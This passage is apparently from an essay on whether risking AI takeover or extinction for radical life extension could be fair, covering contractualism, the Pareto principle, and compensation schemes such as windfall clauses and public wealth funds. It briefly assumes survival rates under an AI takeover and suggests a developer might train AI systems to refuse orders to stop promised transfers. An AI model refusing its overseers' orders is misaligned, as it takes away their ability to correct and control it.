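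Bostrom's suggestion that a 100% chance of misaligned AI might be tolerable therefore depends on the survivors living a long time. On Greenblatt's figures, about 49% of people would survive a takeover on average. For a guaranteed takeover to match the 40 years everyone has now, survivors would need at least 82 years each, or about 126 if we use the square root and assume that exactly 35% die whenever humanity survives. If 89% of people died, survivors would need about 360 years on the plain average, and even longer if life under the AI's control was worse than life today.

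Sparing some people raises the acceptable risk more if the benefits of success would also be unequal. Suppose only a tenth of the population gets treatment after a successful launch, and everyone else keeps their 40 years. With the square root, the acceptable risk of extinction is about 55%. If the disaster would instead kill half the population and leave the rest with 40 years, the acceptable risk rises to about 62%.

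## Does it help that nobody knows who would lose?

In the lottery described earlier, a launch with a 10% risk of extinction raises everyone's life expectancy from 40 years to 158. But if it succeeds, only a tenth of the population gets life extension, and the others have run the risk for nothing. A defender of the launch would say it was a good bet for each of them at the time.

Philosophers disagree about how much it helps that nobody knows who would lose. Some think a person's good prospects are enough to justify exposing them to a risk, while others think people who lose can still complain about what actually happens to them.

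### Prospects and complaints

Contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is right only if we can justify it to everyone it affects. On this view, we should compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so saving one person from death comes before curing any number of headaches.

In 2015 the philosopher Johann Frick argued that the strength of a complaint should depend on a person's prospects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes one of his examples, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they all get one of three vaccines.

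| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| First | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralysed |
| Second | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| Third | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 children whose names we know die because of their genes |

Frick discounts each complaint by the probability of the harm. He therefore prefers the second vaccine to the first and the first to the third, although the second and third would both kill about 1,000 children. He argues mainly by considering one child at a time. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The second vaccine is then worth 9.99 to her, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, a doctor can tell each family that the choice was the best one for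 their child.

Contractualists who judge by outcomes would choose the first vaccine. Among a million children, at least one would almost certainly die with the second, and death is much worse than a paralysed leg. This choice seems very cautious, and Rüger, who favours a version of this approach, suggests that its supporters could also consider the enormous total harm of paralysing a million children.

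Rüger objects to Frick's view because he thinks ignorance shouldn't make so much difference. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 reinforced ones, whose splinters will disfigure the people inside and reduce the value of their lives to 9.5. If we can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's approach would then sacrifice the person in the ordinary box, and Rüger doesn't see why opaque glass should make that acceptable.

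Frick's approach supports a launch followed by a lottery for treatment, but it gives little protection to people who know they will be left out. At a 10% risk, each person who isn't on the treatment list loses four expected years if the launch goes ahead, while each person on the list loses 1,220 if it doesn't. If we measure complaints only in expected years, someone on the list has the strongest complaint, however many people are off it.

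Frick accepts a milder result of this kind. A miner named Jones will die without an expensive rescue, but the same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for 100 other miners. Frick would rescue Jones, whose complaint is stronger than any other individual's, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, it would save 20, and he agrees that rescuing Jones would then go too far. He thinks contractualism must be combined with other principles in such cases, including a concern for the total loss of life. A 10% risk of extinction means about 820 million expected deaths, so that concern would surely apply here too. A contractualist could also say that exposing Bob to death is worse than failing to extend Ann's life, a distinction that the vaccine example doesn't test.

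Judging only by outcomes has a different problem. If the launch succeeds, a person who missed out has lost no years, so it's hard to say what they could object to except the inequality. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a view that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On a view like this, people could object to the danger even if they survived it.

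### Why equal chances might be fairer

Most people think drawing lots for a scarce medicine is fairer than giving it directly to someone. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss two explanations for this view.

On what they call the prophylactic view, equal chances are fairer because they prevent favouritism. A lottery adds nothing if everyone already knows that the person in charge is impartial. Teresa, the stranger in their example of the two medicines, is known to be impartial, so this view gives her no reason to give the boys equal chances. An AI company choosing who gets to live for 1,400 years would probably not be trusted in the same way, so a lottery would be a valuable safeguard.

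On the distributive view, a chance is itself a good, and a lottery gives everyone an equal share of it. An unequal result is less unfair if the people who did badly had a real chance of doing well.

Suppose Bob had a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years and ended up with 40. On the prophylactic view, he can be sure that nobody passed him over for a bad reason, but it doesn't follow that he received anything. On the distributive view, he received the same chance as the winners. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that this chance is worth nothing to his well-being once he loses, because it neither lengthens his life nor makes up for the years he missed. But he did have a fair chance, which satisfies his interest in fair treatment.

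Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open which of the two views is right, but show that their argument about full information is compatible with both, as long as the description of each outcome includes the chances people had. Teresa would then compare an outcome in which both boys have a considerable impairment with one in which one boy has perfect sight and the other has a severe impairment but had an even chance of perfect sight. If that chance makes the second outcome much less unfair, she might choose the riskier medicine after all.

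They also assume that people don't know about their chances, so nobody gains anything from hoping. People waiting for life extension would know about theirs, and years of hope could be pleasant or cruel.

### The person who will be left out

Both Frick's argument and the ex ante Pareto principle refer to a person's prospects as though each person had only one set. The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that a person's prospects depend on how we describe that person.

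A doctor, Penelope, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose is worth 4, and no dose is worth 0. The receptionist reports that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope doesn't know which of them is Alice. If she gives the whole dose to the first arrival, Alice and Belinda each have an expected well-being of 5, which is better for both than splitting the dose. But if she thinks of the same two patients as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, Ms Smith can expect 10 and Ms Jones 0, so splitting the dose is better for Ms Jones.

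To apply this to life extension, suppose Ann and Bob are the whole population and only one of them can be treated. Before the launch, someone draws the winner's name and seals it in an envelope. The launch carries a 10% risk of killing both.

| Description | Life expectancy without launch | Life expectancy with launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 years | 648 years |
| Bob | 40 years | 648 years |
| The person named in the envelope | 40 years | 1,260 years |
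| The person who will be left out | 40 years | 36 years |

If we identify the two people by name, the launch improves each one's prospects. But we also know that one of them will be left out, and that the launch is bad for that person. So whether the launch is an ex ante improvement depends on whether we identify people by name or by descriptions such as "the person who will be left out."

Mahtani argues that "the person who will be left out" refers to a real person, even if the description seems too artificial to count alongside ordinary names. Anyone can also invent a name for whoever fits a description, and we could learn a lot about that person without finding out what they are usually called. If someone who had opened the envelope showed us photographs of the loser and told us about their childhood, we might know the loser better than we knew either Ann or Bob. Treating one set of descriptions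 as the right one would be a moral choice, but the principle was supposed to express only concern for each person.

She considers two ways to repair the principle. The first would count a policy as better if it improves everyone's prospects under at least one set of descriptions. This nearly always amounts to comparing totals. Suppose six people will have well-being of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. We can use an unseen roll of a die to assign them six new descriptions, so that each description is equally likely to refer to any of the six people. The prospects under every description are then 2, the average. The distribution of well-being no longer affects the comparison, so the result is a form of utilitarianism.

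Mahtani prefers the other fix, which requires a policy to be better under every set of descriptions. Bostrom's original gamble passes this test if everyone starts with 40 years, because everyone gets the same result however they are described. The lottery for treatment fails, because the life expectancy of the person who will be left out falls from 40 years to 36. It would pass only if a successful launch gave even the losers 4.4 extra years, the same amount that would make up for a 10% risk if they already knew they weren't on the list.

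The repaired principle also helps Fleurbaey answer the difficult objection that his criterion can reject a bet that is good for one person and makes no difference to anybody else. In Mahtani's version, Martha can have either 4 for certain or a coin toss that gives her 9 on heads and 0 on tails, while Neil has 15 either way. The gamble looks better for Martha and neutral for Neil. But it looks worse for the person described as "Neil if the coin lands heads, and Martha if it lands tails". That person's expected outcome is 9.5 without the gamble (an even chance of 15 or 4) and 7.5 with it (an even chance of 15 or 0), so the repaired principle doesn't require us to choose the gamble.

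Some readers will doubt the repair for this reason, since Neil plainly has nothing to complain about. The principle also becomes very weak. It doesn't condemn the lottery, and we might still favour a launch because of the total years gained, though we couldn't defend the launch as better for everyone.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People's beliefs about their chances can also make their agreement misleading. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor, traditional country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. To simplify slightly, half the people hate the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods to end it. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity because their reasons conflict, and he thinks an organisation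 paying for the bridge shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

In his formal version, two people disagree about both facts and values. One thinks an event is likely and wants what would follow from it, while the other thinks it is unlikely and wants the opposite. When each multiplies probabilities by utilities, the two disagreements cancel out, so both prefer the same gamble.

Unequal access to life extension could produce the same pattern. Suppose a launch has a 90% risk of killing everyone, and success would bring treatment to a tenth of the population. Everyone is certain they will be in that tenth, because they trust their savings, their government, or their friends at AI companies. Each person calculates that launching would give them 0.1 × 1,400 = 140 years, compared with 40 without it, so everyone votes to launch. But average life expectancy would fall to about 18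 years.

Nobody has to be certain for this to happen, since a chance of treatment of about 26% is enough to make a 90% risk look worth taking. An outsider who knows how many places there are can be sure that nine people in ten are wrong, though not which people they are. This differs from Mongin's example, where an outsider can't tell which half of the country is right about the bridge.

Mongin considers restricting the Pareto principle to cases where people agree on both how likely the outcomes are and how good they are. This would exclude the case of the favoured tenth. It would apparently also exclude a fair lottery, since Ann and Bob agree on the odds but want different winners. A gamble in which everyone lives or dies together would still qualify.

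He finds even this restriction inadequate, because people may have private information. For example, Ann and Bob each secretly draw a ball from an urn containing many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Both then say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Only someone who had drawn a white ball would say this, so both did, and the total is two. An observer who hears both answers should therefore reject the claim they agree on. Similarly, if an AI system has two safeguards, two engineers might each discover that a different one is broken. If neither told the other, both could sincerely report that the system was probably safe.

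### What people expect and what they accept

Americans don't seem to believe they will all be in the favoured tenth. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* surveyed 2,012 US adults in spring 2013 about treatments that would let people live to at least 120. Of these adults, 79% said the treatments should be available to everyone who wanted them, but 66% expected that only the wealthy would have access, so at least 45% held both opinions. Some of the 66% may have counted themselves among the wealthy, so the figure doesn't show how many people expected to miss out.

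In Pew's survey, 56% said they would not want the treatments themselves, although 68% thought most other people would. These answers are only a rough guide to attitudes towards rejuvenation, since 54% had never heard of radical life extension and Pew deliberately left vague how healthy people would be at 120. But they cast doubt on the assumption that everybody would value a chance of living 1,400 years.

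In a survey Pew published in 2025, most AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, whereas the public was more likely to expect harm than benefit. If experts judge a launch by their own prospects, they may overestimate how good a bet it is for other people.

*Just Luck* (2013), an experiment by Cappelen, Konow, Sørensen and Tungodden, examined whether people accept unequal results when the opportunities were equal. Participants first chose between safe payments and gambles. The experimenters then combined the earnings of pairs of participants and asked people how to divide the money. Many cared only about whether the opportunities had been equal, but most favoured some redistribution after the gambles. Many also distinguished inequality due to luck from inequality due to different choices.

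The money at stake was trivial compared with a lifespan, and winners could easily share it. But the participants chose their gambles, whereas most people would have no say in whether a company launched superintelligence. Those who missed out could therefore more plausibly blame bad luck than their own choices.

### When the odds are not equal

In all these arguments, everyone has had the same chance of life extension, but nationality and wealth strongly predict who gets new treatments. Suppose again that the richest tenth of the population have a 90% chance of life extension and everyone else has a 1% chance. The average chance is 9.9%, almost the same as in the lottery.

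| | Chance of treatment | Life expectancy at a 10% risk | Life expectancy at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if chances were equal | 9.9% | 157 years | 122 years |
| Richest tenth | 90% | 1,138 years | 885 years |
| Everyone else | 1% | 48 years | 38 years |

Nobody knows for certain who would be treated, yet at a 30% risk the launch is a bad bet for nine people in ten. At a 10% risk it still raises everyone's life expectancy, but the gains are grossly unequal, so on the distributive view the chances do little to make the result fairer. They don't help much on the prophylactic view either, because a high price favours rich people as reliably as a biased official would.

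A farmer in Nigeria already knows where she was born, so it would be little comfort to her if a developer said that anyone could have been born rich. That argument relies again on Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being anybody. If officials had drawn lots instead, they could truthfully tell her that the draw might easily have gone her way.

Ignorance is also a poor excuse when the facts are easy to find. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if Teresa could learn at no cost what a medicine would do to each boy, she should find out, and that she couldn't justify a harmful choice to Bill by saying she hadn't known. Frick would excuse a doctor for not identifying the children a vaccine would fail to protect, but only if the test was too expensive to reasonably expect the doctor to use it. An AI company can easily find out that people in poor countries usually get new medicines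 last.

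## Could a share in the gains be guaranteed to everyone?

Developers who can predict who will miss out could promise to compensate those people. A successful launch would probably create enough wealth to keep the promise. But the promise helps people only if the developers keep it, and they would have to pay after the launch, when they might no longer need anyone's agreement.

### Possible and actual compensation

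In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay any compensation.

Suppose a tenth of the population owns the AI and will get life extension if the launch succeeds, while the other nine-tenths won't. The risk of extinction is 10%. After a successful launch, a tax could make each year of the owners' lives 10% less good and each year of everyone else's lives 20% better. The table converts these changes into years of life at present quality.

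| | No launch | Launch without the tax | Launch with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 40 years | 1,260 years | 1,134 years |
| Everyone else | 40 years | 36 years | 43 years |

The launch passes the Kaldor–Hicks test even without the tax, because the owners could afford to pay it. But the launch is an ex ante improvement only if they do pay, since otherwise everyone else loses four expected years.

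People who doubt that the tax will survive the launch have to discount the money it would provide. If *p* is the chance that the money arrives, someone outside the owning group can expect 0.9 × (40 + 8*p*) years, which is more than 40 only if *p* is above about 56%. A promise of treatment can be much less reliable and still make up for the same risk, because a 0.33% chance of 1,400 years is enough. If treatment adds only 20 years, the chance has to be 22%.

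### A return for exposure to risk

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would share the danger from superintelligence, so they think fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

Bostrom and his co-authors generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially where the harm itself couldn't be compensated because the victim would be dead or the person responsible couldn't pay. They also caution that charging inventors for the dangers they create, without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments.

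For superintelligence, they call the resulting aim universal benefit, which means that everyone alive at the transition gets some share. Guaranteeing only "some" share is too weak, because the benefit needed to compensate the girl grows with the risk. A small annual payment might make up for a 10% risk of extinction, but at a 50% risk, a successful launch would have to double the value of the rest of her life.

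### What growth makes cheap

Bostrom and colleagues argue that generosity would cost very little in a large enough economy. In their example, 5% of world output pays for an income of $40,000 a year for every person, along with futuristic health care. To reach that level with today's population, output would have to grow about 57-fold, or nearly six doublings. That would take around 137 years at 3% annual growth and 22 years at 20%. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks output could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

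Guaranteeing treatment alone might require much less growth. If the treatment cost as much as semaglutide did at its old US list price, treating everyone would take 5% of an economy 17 times the size of today's. If it cost as much as HIV drugs, the world could afford to treat everyone without any growth.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn conclude that in a very rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. They call a reliable minimum of generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. In the economy that had grown 57-fold, 0.1% of output would come to $800 a year for each person now living.

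The argument applies to things that people can have enough of and that a bigger economy can supply, but not to land in a popular city. An income of $40,000 would be only a twentieth of the average in that much larger economy, and a twentieth of today's average is about $700 a year. Recipients could buy as much medicine as someone on $40,000 can now, but they might be no better able to compete for land than someone on $700 is today, so guaranteed housing would protect them better than cash.

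Growth can't give everyone high status either, since moving one person up a ranking moves someone else down. Political power can be shared equally, but its holders lose as much by giving it away in a rich world as in a poor one. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. They favour guaranteeing everyone some power or a set of inalienable rights, which could also help people defend whatever else they had been promised.

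### Who would pay, and who would receive?

The main proposals differ in whom they cover and who could enforce the payers' commitments. None requires anyone to give every person now living a share in the gains from superintelligence.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign | Humanity in general, through bodies not yet chosen | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Courts, under a contract |
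| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Charities or groups that the company selects | Shareholder approval, then growth in the company's value | Mainly the company itself |
| US public wealth fund | Shareholders of large US AI companies | People in America | A new law | The US government |
| Shares in computing power | Owners of data centres | Potentially everyone | Undecided | Undecided |
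| Pooled patents | Patent holders, who accept lower prices | Patients in countries the licence covers | A signed licence | Courts |
| Advance purchase | Governments and donors | Patients in countries they buy for | Delivery of the treatment | Courts, or a third party holding the money |

**The windfall clause** is a promise by an AI company to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests rates that work like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in a year when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes $24 billion in the 1% bracket and $464 billion in the 20% bracket, or $488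 billion in total. This is about $60 for each person now living, enough for a treatment priced like HIV drugs but not for one priced like semaglutide.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall. But a clause needs only a company's signature, not the political majority required for a tax, and its money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue usually does. They worry that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying, and admit that a clause alone probably can't stop a company that intends to break it.

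They also argue that American law would allow managers to sign, because courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost at the time of the promise. If a company has a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion, and would then owe the same amount every year, the expected cost today is about $650 million, only 60% more than the biggest corporate donor gave in 2015. At a 20% chance, the expected cost would rise to $13 billion, so a company close to superintelligence would find signing much harder to justify to its shareholders than a company that signed early.

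**Anthropic's fund** is a more limited version of the idea. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that, at the announcement, the company had not disclosed the baseline or how it would govern the fund.

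KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the company was expecting a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it filed to go public. At that valuation, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion, enough for a single payment of about $9 to each person in the world. The fund might make payments to "specific populations", but Anthropic owns it and outsiders have no right to the money. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the public as well as investors, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so.

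*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes one class of Anthropic shares with a normal claim on profits but no general vote, and a single founders' share with 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits. A public fund could receive either money or influence from such a company without the other.

**A public wealth fund** could have both. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of the stock of the largest US AI companies as a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that harmed Americans. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Divided among everyone in the world, the same money would come to $43 each, about the price of a year of HIV drugs.

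Sanders justifies the tax by saying that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise treats shared profits partly as a return for the human work in AI's training data. That reasoning would entitle people everywhere to a share, but the bill would pay only people in America. The bill is not law, and The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* describes it as unlikely to pass.

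The Trump administration has also shown interest in public stakes. Vice President JD Vance prefers what he calls "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. But Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for public stakes existed in June, when the president was preparing to discuss the idea with AI companies.

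Public ownership could make people safer or less safe. A commission with half the votes could stop a dangerous launch. But a pause would cost money to both a public that relied on AI dividends and a government that had already planned to spend them. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit.

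**Shares in computing power** would give people part of what AI runs on. In 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested on a podcast that everyone might get a slice of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. If most income goes to the owners of compute, as in Restrepo's model, an equal slice would give everyone a real share of the wealth. But AI chips go out of date quickly, so people would need a claim on new capacity every year. The data centres' operators could also cut off people's access to their share.

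**Pooled patents and advance purchase** address access to treatment directly. The Medicines Patent Pool, which began in 2010, persuades drug companies to let other manufacturers make cheap copies for poorer countries. Companies can also license manufacturers themselves. In 2024 the American company Gilead allowed six manufacturers to make lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, for 120 countries. By late 2025 some of them had agreed to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027. These licences are binding contracts, but Gilead chose the countries and left out Brazil and Mexico.

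In an advance purchase, buyers agree to buy a product before it is available. Starting in 2009, donors put $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers agreed to charge those countries no more than $3.50 a dose. The World Bank guaranteed the donors' money, so manufacturers didn't have to trust each donor to pay. COVAX showed that money is not enough to secure doses if governments can block their export. A contract for life extension would therefore need to include the right to make the treatment in several countries.

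The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, comes closer to a general guarantee. Under it, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation, in return for access to samples of dangerous pathogens. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect and doesn't cover ageing.

### When the promise falls due

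Before an AI launch, the public has some power to refuse. Governments can close data centres, workers can leave, and investors can withhold money. A developer who needs their cooperation has a reason to promise them a share of the gains. After a successful launch, the developer may have an AI that can do the work, raise the money and defend the data centres. The developer might then gain more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. People who foresee this will refuse the launch, even if a promise the developer was certain to keep would have left both sides better off.

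*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this reasoning to the United States and China. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it developed superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, but once one side has won, it no longer gains anything from the deal.

The opportunity to agree on a split could close before anyone wins. Suppose the value of resources to a country rises with the square root of its share. Half of everything is then worth about 71% as much as all of it, so a country would accept an equal split only while it thought its chance of winning was below 71%. A leading country would accept an 80% share even if its chance was as high as 89%.

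Even institutions that voters can punish sometimes cut payments. Alaska's constitution protects the savings in its oil fund but not the yearly dividend to residents. In 2016 the governor cut that dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Alaskans could still vote, but votes might count for much less after a launch that made a government independent of its voters.

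Abundance makes a promise to share the gains cheaper to keep. If treatment for everyone took a thousandth of an owner's wealth, a little goodwill or fear of embarrassment could be enough to make the owner pay. A promise of cheap treatment is therefore more believable than a promise to share land or political power. AI could also help enforce such promises, for example by checking whether countries were following a treaty. A developer might train its systems to carry out the promised transfers and refuse orders to stop them, but this protects people only if they can verify the training and the developer can't undo it later.

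### Transfers before the risk

The safest transfers are the ones people receive while they can still refuse the launch. Elon Musk has promised one share of SpaceX to every child in America in 2027. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) put the total value at about $10.7 billion. If he did this, the children would own something before any later success. But he gave few details, children elsewhere would get nothing, and a share worth about $146 would be little compensation for a risk of death.

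Sanders's stock tax would also move ownership before most of the gains arrived, but the value of any share afterwards would depend on courts and governments still respecting property rights. Money that people spend before the launch avoids this problem, but it can't easily make up for a large risk. For someone who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years and faces a 10% risk of extinction, the transfer would have to make the years before the launch 30% better if the launch is ten years away, and nearly three times as good if it is two years away.

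Control over something the developer needs can last longer than a cash payment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many groups. A country that could make the treatment itself wouldn't have to rely on another country's generosity. Governments could require developers to license treatments in advance, and manufacturers could build factories before knowing exactly what they would make.

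Spreading capabilities might also increase the danger, because competing developers could neglect safety to get ahead, as Bostrom and colleagues warn. If spreading them raised the risk of extinction from 10% to 15% but also raised a poor person's chance of treatment from 1% to 50%, that person's life expectancy would rise from 48 years to 612. A rich person with a 90% chance of treatment either way would lose about 63 years of life expectancy. People who already expect to benefit may therefore oppose the arrangements that would make a guarantee believable.

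### People whom payment can't reach

Nobody can repay a person who dies in the launch. If a partial catastrophe killed half the population, the survivors could receive everything the guarantee promised, but the dead would have only what they got beforehand. Life insurance could pay their families, if the families and the insurer survived. Promising more money after a success would make the launch a better gamble for each person beforehand, but it would do nothing for those who died.

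Even if kept, a promise to treat all people now living within ten years would come too late for the roughly 600 million who would die while they waited. They could instead receive better care, or money for their relatives. In a footnote, Bostrom and his co-authors mention cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. But nobody has ever revived a frozen person, so cryonics would offer at best a small chance of treatment.

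Governments could save some of them by training staff and building clinics early. If this cut the wait from ten years to five, the share of 70-year-olds who died before treatment would fall from 27% to about 12%.
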